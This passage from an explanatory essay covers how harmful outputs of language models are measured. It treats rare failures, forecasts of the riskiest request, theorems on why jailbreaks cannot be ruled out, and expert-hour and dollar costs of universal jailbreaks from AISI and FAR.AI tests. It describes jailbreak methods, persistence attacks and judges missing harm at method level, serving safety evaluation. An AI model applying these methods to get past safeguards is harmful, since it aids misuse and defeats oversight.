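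An evaluator can also apply the idea to requests, by sampling more heavily from those likely to cause trouble and correcting for this afterwards. Williams and colleagues suggest using this to help replay find rarer failures. Kim and colleagues tried it on school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers, and in the best case it cut the number of answers needed by a factor of 156. The reduction was so large because the failures were concentrated. On one problem, about 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, came from versions that contained the fraction 2/7. This pattern would have been hard to predict, and a small random test could easily have missed it.

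### How much the wording matters

The probability of a harmful answer also depends heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without changing the meaning or trying to defeat any safeguard. The probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

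Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such differences if the estimates are noisy. But when Angell and colleagues sampled the original models on the wordings with the highest estimates, harmful answers appeared after fewer tries, as the estimates implied.

The probability of a harmful answer to one wording of a request is a poor guide to the risk from its topic. Suppose that users choose among 25 wordings equally often, one has a 19% chance of producing a harmful answer, and each of the others has a one-in-a-million chance. The average over all users is then 0.19/25, or about 0.8%. An evaluator who tested only one of the safer wordings would underestimate that average by a factor of nearly 8,000, however many samples they took. Evaluators therefore usually learn more by testing more wordings than by taking more samples of one.

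### Forecasting the riskiest request

Users send far more requests than even a good test set contains, so the riskiest request will probably arrive after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how risky it will be. They measure each test request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces the harmful output, then track how quickly the highest values rise as the test set grows and extend the trend.

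The quantity they forecast is an extreme quantile. Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. In a test of 1,000 requests, p(100) is roughly the tenth-highest value and p(1,000) roughly the highest. In a deployment with 100,000 requests, the riskiest should be near p(100,000), which the test is too small to contain. Jones and colleagues first convert each probability p to a score:

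s = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima, gives reason to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. The logarithm of the share of requests that exceed a score falls along a straight line as the score rises. That share is 1/n at the score for p(n), so

log(1/n) = a × s(n) + b, and therefore s(n) = −(log n + b)/a

where a is negative. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, put in a larger n, and convert the score back to a probability:

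p(n) = exp(−exp(−s(n)))

In effect, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p(n) by the same factor. Suppose p(100) is one in a million (10⁻⁶) and p(1,000) is one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Then −log p(n) falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is two thirds. Applying it twice more gives about 2.67 and then 1.78, so the forecast is 1 in 460 for 10,000 requests and 1 in 60 for 100,000, far higher than the risk from any request in the test.

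Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance, then used small samples of these to forecast the highest risk in larger samples. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close.

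The average forecast error across all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% of forecasts outside a factor of ten must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the errors were small in absolute terms. Still, a developer relying on a single forecast couldn't know whether it was badly wrong.

The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The bell curve mostly reflects ordinary requests, which are a poor guide to the extreme ones.

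For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because a model can compute that in a single step. Many other sentences can convey the same information, so the figures understate the chance of a harmful answer. In a smaller test that sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest request would get a harmful answer in more than half of attempts.

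Angell and colleagues fill this gap by using importance sampling estimates in a similar forecast. They report that estimates from 30% of their reworded requests were good predictors of the worst case among the other 70%. But this was an easy test, because the second group was only a little over twice the size of the first, and the random split would have put rewordings of the same question in both.

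Every forecast of this kind depends on test requests and later requests coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by drawing both from one pool. They suggest that developers can approximate it with past traffic or a small trial, but a new feature or a new group of users can bring requests unlike any in the past. The length of the extrapolation adds uncertainty too, because they tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 requests to 2.5 billion spans more than six. They expect the trend to continue that far, but say that checking it directly would be prohibitively expensive.

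### Between the average and the attacker

The expected number of harmful outputs is the average failure rate multiplied by the number of requests, so the average already accounts for rare failures. How accurately an evaluator must know the rate depends on how much harm one failure can do. An ordinary average is precise enough for failures whose harm adds up gradually, such as wrong dates. If a single failure could be catastrophic, the evaluator needs to know whether the rate is one in a million or one in a billion, and a test of 10,000 requests cannot distinguish them. Yang and colleagues write about failures of this kind, such as agents that might delete a company's database or make an irreversible payment.

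This standard's concern for the worst case brings it closer to the one security engineers use, but it still weights each request by how often people send it. A wording that always produces a harmful answer but appears in only one message in 100 billion would cause one harmful output about every 40 days at ChatGPT's volume. A red team that found it would report a success rate of 100%. If people ask a question 10 million times a day and it gets a harmful answer once in a million times, it would cause ten harmful outputs a day, yet a red team that tried it 100 times would almost certainly see none.

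Jones and colleagues add that a search for the input most likely to cause a failure can also miss failures if it covers the wrong inputs. If the concern is deliberate misuse, though, how often ordinary users encounter failures is the wrong measure.

### Judges, closed models and attackers

Estimates of rare failures depend more on the judge than averages do, because a few false alarms can outnumber the real failures. Judges also disagree. Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B responded inconsistently to 32% of harmful prompts according to one automated judge and 27.3% according to another.

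Importance sampling can make a judge's mistakes worse. In the earlier example, each harmful answer had a weight of 0.0002. Refusals had a weight of about 2, because the original model refuses nearly always and the unsafe version only half the time. If the judge wrongly flags a single refusal among the 500 answers, it adds 2/500, or 0.004, to an estimate that should be 0.0001. People can prevent this by reading the flagged answers, which is feasible for a few hundred. Harmful answers that the judge misses are much harder to find, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harm that a judge doesn't recognize.

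Most of these methods also need access to the model's internals. Angell and colleagues alter its activity, Yang and colleagues alter its parameters, and Liu and colleagues read its internal state to decide which partial answers to copy. Developers can do this with their own models, but outside researchers can do it only with open-weight models. For the leading commercial systems, the public therefore depends on developers to make and publish these estimates.

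Eshra and colleagues show that outsiders can sometimes estimate how often rare outputs occur without such access. Using only prompts and responses, they estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write excessively long answers. Their method keeps the prompts with the longest answers, tries variations on them, and repeats the process with a higher threshold each time. If each round keeps the top tenth, prompts that survive three rounds represent about one in 1,000 of the original distribution. This works because length is a matter of degree, so it shows which prompts are getting closer to an excessively long answer. A flat refusal doesn't show how close the model came to complying, so the method is hard to extend to harmful content.

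None of these methods covers people who adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues did use requests for dangerous information, but a model wrote them all without seeing how the target responded. Someone who reads each refusal and tries something else will soon be sending prompts outside the distribution the forecast assumes. Even if the estimated tail risk is small, that person may find a wording that gets a harmful output and that ordinary users would not produce in years of traffic.

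## What a model can be induced to say at all

Under the strictest of the four standards, a model passes only if no input whatever makes it produce a given behavior, however rare or hard to find that input may be. If p(x) is the elicitation probability for input x, the model passes when

max p(x) ≤ t

where the maximum covers every possible input and t is the highest chance the evaluator will accept.

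If t is zero, the standard is useless unless the software always picks the most probable token. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) points out that a language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero. It therefore gives every possible text a probability above zero too. Any model that samples from its full distribution would fail, even on a question about gardening, because of answers so improbable that nobody will ever see them.

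*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) describes the defender's goal as a system that never outputs an unsafe response, so a defense is only as good as its result against the best attack. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025), finding that worst case exactly is intractable for most practical systems. Researchers bound it from two sides. A successful attack shows that the worst case is at least that bad, and a mathematical certificate shows that it is no worse than some limit. Certificates have worked on small image classifiers, but they are much harder to obtain for language models because the models are large and natural language is so varied.

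### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

The best-known theoretical argument that models fail comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a trained model's distribution over text, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad part before anyone has typed anything. Each sentence has a score for the behavior in question, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem rests on four assumptions:

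- The weight α is above zero.
- The bad part's average score stays at or below some negative number γ, whatever text came before.
- The two parts stay distinguishable. However long the text, each further sentence from the bad part provides on average more than a fixed amount of evidence, β, about which part it came from.
- The model's parameters are frozen, so only the prompt can change its behavior.

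Under these assumptions, for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is at most

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The proof uses the fact that a model continues a text in keeping with what came before. After a prompt s, the odds that the continuation comes from the bad part are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

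Each sentence of a prompt typical of the bad part multiplies these odds by about e^β, so they grow exponentially, and the rarity of the behavior affects only their starting value. Suppose β is 5, at the low end of the values that Wolf and colleagues consider possible for Meta's Llama models, and ε is 0.1. If α is one in a billion, the formula gives 4.9 sentences. If the behavior is a thousand times rarer, with α at one in a trillion, it gives 6.3.

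Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common precautions. If the developer samples n answers and shows the user only the best, the required prompt grows by (log n)/β sentences. Standing instructions to behave well lengthen the required prompt roughly in proportion to their own length. In a conversation, the model's good replies count as evidence for the good part, so the user must write more.

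They also ran experiments on Llama 2 13B chat. They estimated that about three sentences should be enough to change its behavior, and it changed at about that length. Nobody can extract the two parts from a real model, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used it in place of the bad part. The results support the mechanism but don't establish that models really are such mixtures, which the researchers leave to future work. They also estimated that β was about five times as large for the chat model as for the same model before its safety training, so they conjectured that such training makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to single out.

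The theorem does not cover filters outside the model, methods that change a model's internal activity as it answers, or behavior that training has removed completely. It assumes that the bad part of the model keeps its weight and continues to behave badly however long the text becomes, and a model can give every text a tiny probability without meeting that assumption. The theorem also doesn't cover accuracy, because a prompt may get a model to try to describe a chemical synthesis but can't supply chemistry that the model is unable to work out.

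### Later proofs, and filters outside the model

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, still summarizes the result much as its discoverers did: methods that only weaken a bad behavior cannot guarantee safety against jailbreaks. Other proofs reach similar conclusions. *Mission Impossible* (2024) shows that even an attacker who can alter a request only in limited ways is likely to succeed unless the model's possible answers lie almost entirely in a very safe region. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that when a model represents instructions and data in the same way, training can improve its average behavior but can't guarantee its worst-case behavior. According to *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), if one adversarial prompt exists, infinitely many do. Real models accept prompts of limited length,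 so the true number is finite, but far too large for a developer to block one at a time.

Jiang and Haghtalab prove that a transformer, the design behind most language models, can produce any chosen output given the right input, for all but a negligible set of parameter values. Training therefore cannot rule any output out. But their proof assumes direct control over the numbers that a transformer computes with, and a chatbot's user can only type words. They say that their theorems don't directly apply to typed prompts.

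Filters are the most obvious way around Wolf and colleagues' theorem. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no filter much faster than the model itself can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof uses a harmful request hidden in a puzzle that takes a set amount of computation to solve, more than the filter can perform but within the model's capacity. They also describe cases in which no efficient filter can recognize harmful answers. Both proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions. The proofs establish only that such models exist, and Ball and colleagues grant that the ones they construct may behave in contrived ways, so the results don't show that a filter on any actual chatbot must fail.

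Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study a program that rewrites prompts before the model receives them. They prove that it can't do all of the following:

- treat similar prompts similarly (continuity)
- leave safe prompts unchanged
- make every output safe

Suppose each prompt has a danger score, prompts below a threshold are safe, and a series of safe prompts gets arbitrarily close to a prompt exactly at the threshold. The program leaves every prompt in the series unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave the prompt at the threshold unchanged, even though that prompt isn't safe.

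A computer has checked the proof, but the theorem covers little of what developers do. Bhatt and colleagues list defenses it doesn't cover, including safety training, output filters, human review and classifiers that block a prompt outright, all of which developers use. The theorem also shows only that a prompt at the threshold gets through. To show that some clearly unsafe prompts do too, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that danger rises steeply near the threshold.

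### The argument from universal failure

If every model fails the strictest standard, that standard can't show which of two models is safer, whether a new safeguard helped, or which model to release, unless the answer is always to release none. Schwinn and colleagues make a similar point about attackers with no limits, who can usually get past any defense. They consider such attackers more useful for checking that a test works than as a realistic threat model.

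The premise has good support in practice. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), records universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system the institute had tested. It also found that jailbreaking some models had come to take more expert time. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, estimates that the cost of jailbreaking varies more than a hundredfold across four leading models. Judging models only by whether a jailbreak exists misses these differences.

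The main objection is that a single success can be enough for a catastrophe, even if the model's average failure rate is low. If someone obtains a working method for making a biological weapon, it doesn't matter how many requests the model refused first, and that person can pass the method on.

This is a good reason to be much stricter about a few behaviors, but the effort needed to induce them still matters. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to obtain such a method, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding an input that works. The chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5%. If better safeguards cut each person's chance to one in a million, the yearly chance falls to 0.1%. The model fails the strictest standard either way, but the safeguards removed nearly all the risk. If even 0.1% is too high, the developer has to make sure that the model lacks the ability or that these people can't use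 it.

### Which induced outputs are failures

"The model produced harmful text" can describe very different events. In the mildest case, a user supplies an offensive paragraph and the model repeats it. Jiang and Haghtalab observe that an attacker must already know the text in detail to obtain it this way, so the method can't reveal new dangerous information to the attacker. Repetition is also poor evidence of what a model has learned. With direct control over the input, Jiang and Haghtalab made GPT-2, released in 2019, output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article.

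Repetition matters more when the output is an action. An attacker may know the exact path a drone must follow to hit something but still need the drone's control system to fly that path. Similarly, a software agent can repeat a command by running it. If it runs a stranger's command to delete files, it has failed badly, whereas a chatbot that repeats an insult to the person who typed it has done little wrong.

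Fiction is harder to judge. A novelist who asks for a murderer's threatening speech wants menacing lines, and a model that writes them has done its job. The same words would be a serious failure if the model addressed them to a user in distress. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* acknowledges that what counts as unsafe can depend on the prompt, but it studies only text that is harmful in any context. It is useful to remove the story and see what is left. If the murderer's speech contains accurate instructions for making a poison, the fictional setting doesn't excuse it, because a reader can follow those instructions.

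A user can also lie. Suppose someone says that a locked laptop is theirs and asks how to reset the password. If they stole it, the model has helped a thief, but its answer was reasonable given what it had been told. This defense is weaker for more dangerous requests. If a model gives out the details of a dangerous pathogen to anyone who claims to be a virologist, and nobody checks the claim, the safeguard only stops people who are unwilling to lie. The developer's rule has then failed, even though the individual answer may look reasonable.

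The clearest failure is when a model gives a user real help with causing harm that they didn't already have. Uplift is how much a model raises someone's chance of causing harm, compared with having no model. Repeating existing text gives almost no uplift, while correctly answering a question the user couldn't answer may give a lot. An answer has to be correct as well as forbidden to count as uplift, and a jailbreak can make a model's answers worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that many jailbreaks of the time made answers less useful, by up to 91%, and that the drop was no smaller for more capable models.

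Newer models keep most of their capabilities when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested five of Anthropic's models on multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology, with and without 28 jailbreaks. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five, lost on average 33.1% of its score when jailbroken, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost only 7.7%. The questions stand in for harmful work, and performance may drop more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost 40%. Still, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable.

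### One lucky sample or reliable access

Even when an answer gives real help, "can be induced" may mean that it came up once or that the user can have it whenever they like. If an input has elicitation probability p, the chance that all of k independent tries succeed is

pᵏ

An input that works one time in ten has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten tries, but a 1 in 10 billion chance of working all ten times. An input that works 95% of the time has an almost 100% chance of working at least once in ten tries and a 60% chance of working all ten times.

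How much this matters depends on what the user needs. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies contrasts a model that says something toxic once with a universal jailbreak that consistently yields accurate harmful information over the many exchanges a harmful project requires. One success is enough for an embarrassing screenshot. A project that needs ten good answers would take about 100 requests with the weaker input and about 11 with the stronger. The user would also have to recognize the good answers, which is hardest for those who most need the help, and the extra requests give the developer more chances to notice.

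Resending a harmful request unchanged can be enough to get an answer, as the tests with 10,000 tries per request showed, but the answer may be useless. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repetition alone had a success rate of 100% when any answer without typical refusal phrases counted as a success, 50% when another model graded the answers, and 42% in an informal review by hand.

Some researchers want to count only repeatable successes. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) object that standard scoring treats an input that works once in ten attempts the same as one that works every time. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, measured success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. But the drop vanished when they made the automated judge always give the same verdict on the same answer. They conclude that the drop came entirely from randomness in the judge,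 so their figures measure how unreliable the grading was rather than how often the jailbreaks stop working.

A user can also get a harmful answer through persistence, without any special wording. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open-weight models on two requests, one for specialized medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the same harmful goal. The table shows the share of replies that an automated judge rated safe, as a range over the six combinations of model and request.

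| Point in the conversation | Safe replies |
|---|---|
| First reply | 85–100% |
| Sixth reply | 38–61% |
| 51st reply | 15–44% |

Conversations continued after the first unsafe reply, so the later figures include models whose earlier unsafe replies may have made further ones more likely. Under Wolf and colleagues' theorem, a bad reply becomes part of the text and adds weight to the bad part of the model, while a refusal adds weight to the good part. Salmani and Lewis also think the history of the conversation matters, because safety kept falling even when the simulated user's messages became milder, but they did not isolate the cause. The study used only two requests and one judge, so it shows that such a decline can happen but not how common it is.

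A model that refuses a harmful request once may comply by chance on a retry, or after 50 rounds of argument. Limiting repeated requests would help with retries, while long arguments call for monitoring whole conversations instead of single messages.

### Why capability tests take the maximum

Evaluators who measure dangerous capabilities deliberately look for the most a model can do. They want to know whether it could, for example, help someone make a pathogen, and a refusal leaves that open. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), some researchers therefore test "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training to refuse. Others give models tools or slightly modify their parameters. If s is a way of getting the model to do its best, such as a style of instruction or a set of tools, the measured capability is

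C = max score(s)

taken over everything the evaluator tries. A low score may only mean that the evaluator asked badly, while a high score on a demanding task is hard to get by accident. Underestimating a dangerous ability is also the worse mistake, because safeguards may fail after release, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train the refusals away.

Taking the maximum can also overstate a model's ability. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 50% with each of ten styles of instruction, and the evaluator tries each on a separate set of 100 questions. Chance alone would raise the best of the ten scores to about 58%. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the best style on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. That score describes what the model could do without its safeguards, but not how hard it would be to get past them.

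Propensities need a different measure, because more of a tendency isn't always better or always worse. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A model that is too cautious takes the first option, a reckless one takes the third, and only a model between these extremes takes the second, which is worth the most on average.

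In their mathematical model, the chance of success at a task that depends on ability θ is

σ(a × (θ − b))

where b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply success depends on ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. For a propensity θ, they multiply two such curves:

σ(a × (θ − l)) × σ(a × (u − θ))

The product is high only when θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues rescale it so that the chance of success reaches 1 in the middle of that band. They used prompts to push models toward one extreme or the other, then estimated θ from the models' answers. Those estimates predicted behavior on new tasks, and combining capability with propensity gave better predictions than using either alone.

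Scoring a trait by the most extreme output a model can be induced to give would be misleading. If one prompt can make a model extremely cautious and another can make it extremely reckless, the model would get the top score for both traits, though it may be neither in ordinary use. A capability score can't replace a measure of propensity either. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose unsafe options when they act as agents, found that this tendency was only weakly related to a model's general ability.

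## Security engineering judges by the cost of the best attack

Security engineers also look for the worst that a system can do, but they want to know how much effort it would take someone to cause it. They pay little attention to average behavior because an attacker picks the input. Suppose a login page rejects every wrong password except one 20-character string, which opens any account. Customers could mistype their passwords for centuries without entering that string, so the page's failure rate in ordinary use would be practically zero. But the page would not protect any account from a thief who knew the string. The string's rarity helps only if the thief has to guess it, and someone who could read the page's code might find it in an afternoon.

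### Threat models, Kerckhoffs's principle and work factors

An engineer can't estimate how much effort an attack takes without a threat model, which describes the attacker's skills, time, access and goals. The same lock may take a locksmith a minute to open and a novice all day. For a chatbot, the threat model might describe a trained biologist with a week and ordinary paid access who wants information about pathogens. A model that is secure enough against that person could still be defenseless against someone who had downloaded its parameters.

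Cryptographers state their threat models exactly. When they study AES, a cipher in which sender and receiver share a key, they usually assume that the attacker doesn't know the key but can get any number of texts of their choice encrypted. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on a weakened version of AES that needs about 2¹⁰⁵ such encryptions. No real attacker could collect that many, but cryptographers still study such attacks because a design that survives an unrealistically strong attacker has a safety margin against real ones.

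A threat model also has to include what the attacker knows. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands, as long as the key stayed secret. Soldiers lose equipment, and an army can change a key far more quickly than it can replace a machine. Cryptographers now routinely follow Kerckhoffs's principle by publishing their full designs and inviting others to break them.

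For an AI developer, the principle means that security shouldn't depend on attackers not knowing how its filters work. But a chatbot has no equivalent of a key. Honest users and attackers type into the same text box, and unless the developer checks who they are, it can tell them apart only by what they type. This is one reason attacks on models take hours, while attacks on good ciphers would take longer than the age of the universe.

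The work factor is the effort the best attack needs. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts new cryptographic designs into categories on this basis. For a design to qualify for the lowest category, any successful attack on it must require at least as much computing as a search for a 128-bit key. There are 2¹²⁸ such keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and on average an attacker would have to try half of them. At a trillion keys a second, that would take about 5 billion billion years. The search would eventually succeed, so even a design that meets the requirement is breakable in principle, but it is secure in practice because no attacker has enough computing power to carry out the attack.

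### Minutes for safes, points for smart cards

Under ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), testers attack a safe with tools and rate it by how long it holds out. According to the retailer Safe & Vault Store, a TL-15 safe must resist for 15 minutes of net working time and a TL-30 safe for 30. Net working time leaves out the pauses between bouts of drilling and cutting, so it is usually only a fraction of the time a real break-in takes.

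A TL-30 rating gives a safe's owner an idea of how soon an alarm must bring help, because nobody expects the safe to keep a burglar out forever. American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, a manufacturer's guide, says insurers may require a rated safe for some levels of cover. The ordinary TL-15 and TL-30 tests cover only the door and front face, so a buyer who worries about the other sides needs a separate rating, TL-30x6.

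Smart cards and network equipment have too many kinds of weakness to be rated by attack time alone. Laboratories evaluate such products under the Common Criteria, an international security standard whose method scores each attack on five factors and adds up the points. The total is the attack potential an attacker needs to succeed. The table shows the scores for an invented attack on an electronic door lock, first when a laboratory discovers it and then after somebody has published instructions and begun selling a cheap tool.

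| Factor | Range of points | In the laboratory | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Three weeks: 4 | One hour: 0 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (several experts) | One expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (critical secrets) | Restricted documents: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Access to the product | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | Moderate: 4 | Easy: 1 |
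| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built tools) | Specialized: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | | 21 | 1 |

A total of 0 to 9 points means an attacker with "basic" potential can succeed. The higher bands are enhanced-basic (10 to 13), moderate (14 to 19), high (20 to 24) and beyond high (25 or more). At 21 points, the lock withstands attackers with up to moderate potential. At 1 point, the same lock earns no rating. The easiest attack sets the result, so a product with ten attacks at 24 points and one at 5 also gets no rating.

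### A design withdrawn before anyone used it

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers intended it to resist quantum computers, which could break most of the signature schemes now in use. In May 2026, it and eight other candidates reached the third round of a NIST competition for new standards. On July 28, Anthropic published a better attack on it, which the AI model Claude Mythos Preview had developed in about 60 hours for about $100,000. The researcher who supervised the work was not a specialist in this branch of cryptography.

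Anthropic demonstrated the attack on HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a target for cryptanalysts. The attack reduced the expected work from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic's program recovers a key in about three hours and 42 minutes on a single large server.

The versions meant for real use were still far too hard to break in practice. For HAWK-512, the smaller of them, the estimated work fell from 2¹⁵⁰ operations to 2¹⁰⁸, which would take a machine doing a billion billion operations a second about 10 million years. But HAWK-512 was supposed to be as hard to break as a 128-bit key, and NIST estimates that searching for such a key takes about 2¹⁴³ operations. The new estimate fell short of that requirement, which the old one had met.

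The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. On their website, Hawk, they explain that simple remedies such as doubling the parameters would make the scheme uncompetitive with other designs of its type. Nobody had deployed HAWK or been harmed. It failed only because the best attack required too little computation. It would have done as well as ever on a test of typical behavior, since it still produced valid signatures and rejected random forgeries.

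A design can stay in use even after someone finds a faster attack. On the same day, Anthropic published its attack on weakened AES. The attack was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but no one had to replace AES, because the attack covers only seven of the full cipher's ten rounds of scrambling and remains impractical even against those seven.

The HAWK case also exposes a weakness of the measure. HAWK was no harder to break in 2024 than in 2026, but in 2024 nobody had found the attack. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) points out that the attack used familiar tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The old figure of 2¹⁵⁰ therefore partly reflected how hard people had looked. Any security estimate based on the best known attack has this problem, and it is worse for language models, which people have studied for much less time and which change every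 few months.

### Expert hours

AISI measures how much expert time it takes to attack a model. Its staff looked for a universal jailbreak covering biological misuse in each of two leading systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes for the older system, using a vulnerability that was already public, and more than seven hours for the newer one, because they had to develop a new jailbreak.

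A UK government press release of December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. AISI did not name the two systems, so part of the gap may reflect a difference between developers. Chance also affects how long a search takes, since a team that finds jailbreaks at a steady average rate of one every seven hours has a 13% chance of finding one in the first hour.

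Even after a 40-fold improvement, the attack takes little effort by the standards of other security products. On the Common Criteria scale, seven hours of one expert's work with public information, unlimited access and ordinary equipment would score 6 points, all for expertise. That is in the lowest band, while smart card makers usually aim to resist attackers in the 20 to 24 band. AISI does expect a novice to take far longer than its experts.

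How hard a model is to attack also depends on the type of harm. Davies reports that AISI took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The model was well protected only where its developer had concentrated its effort. Some safeguards, such as an extra model that monitors conversations, may cover just one category of request. AISI adds that a subject with few harmless uses may be easier to defend, because a filter can be strict without blocking much legitimate work.

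A developer therefore can't quote the five-hour figure for the whole model, just as a safe's front-face rating doesn't cover its back. It also can't expect more capable models to solve the problem. AISI found that general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack in data from a public competition. The large gains in resistance came from deliberate investment in safeguards. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" because it depends on who is attacking and what they already know.

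### A price in dollars

FAR.AI tried to make the measurement repeatable by replacing the expert with a program. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 components of known jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They tried these on four leading models in July 2026, though Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested about two weeks before the other three.

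The test had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, Timm and colleagues tested each combination in three stages, separately for each model and area:

1. They tried it on 8 requests and kept it if it worked on at least half.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 other requests, again keeping those that worked on at least half.
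3. They ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75%.

The 75% threshold excludes lucky successes, but it would also exclude a combination that worked on 53 of the 72 requests, which an attacker would find very useful. In a check of 600 answers, the automated graders missed 23.6% of the successes that people identified and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. The strict threshold and the missed successes both suggest that the published counts are too low. However, the graders checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, not whether it was correct, so a universal jailbreak in this test doesn't necessarily give anyone real help.

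| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among the expert's 500 | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. About 6% of the random combinations worked on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 2% of the random combinations worked, compared with about 46% of the expert's.

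The dollar figures are simple averages, the total spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. A real attacker might need only one, and would have to make sure that it worked reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost for someone who tests combinations one by one and stops at the first good one:

cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

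The attacker screens each combination on 8 requests and runs only the promising ones on a full set of 103. If a share s passes the screening, the average number of attempts per combination is

8 + s × (103 − 8)

With s at 10%, this takes 17.5 attempts instead of 103. By this estimate, a jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in every area except biology. Without screening, the estimates rise to $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini.

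The choice of method can greatly change a headline figure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that $24 was enough to break Grok 4.5 for cyberattacks, while the one-by-one estimate for the same case is $206. The models ranked in the same order under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking is much more reliable than the prices. All the prices include only the charges for using the model and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. Someone starting from nothing would also have to build the tools, and might lose accounts when the developer noticed many questions about weapons.

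### What a lower bound on cost means

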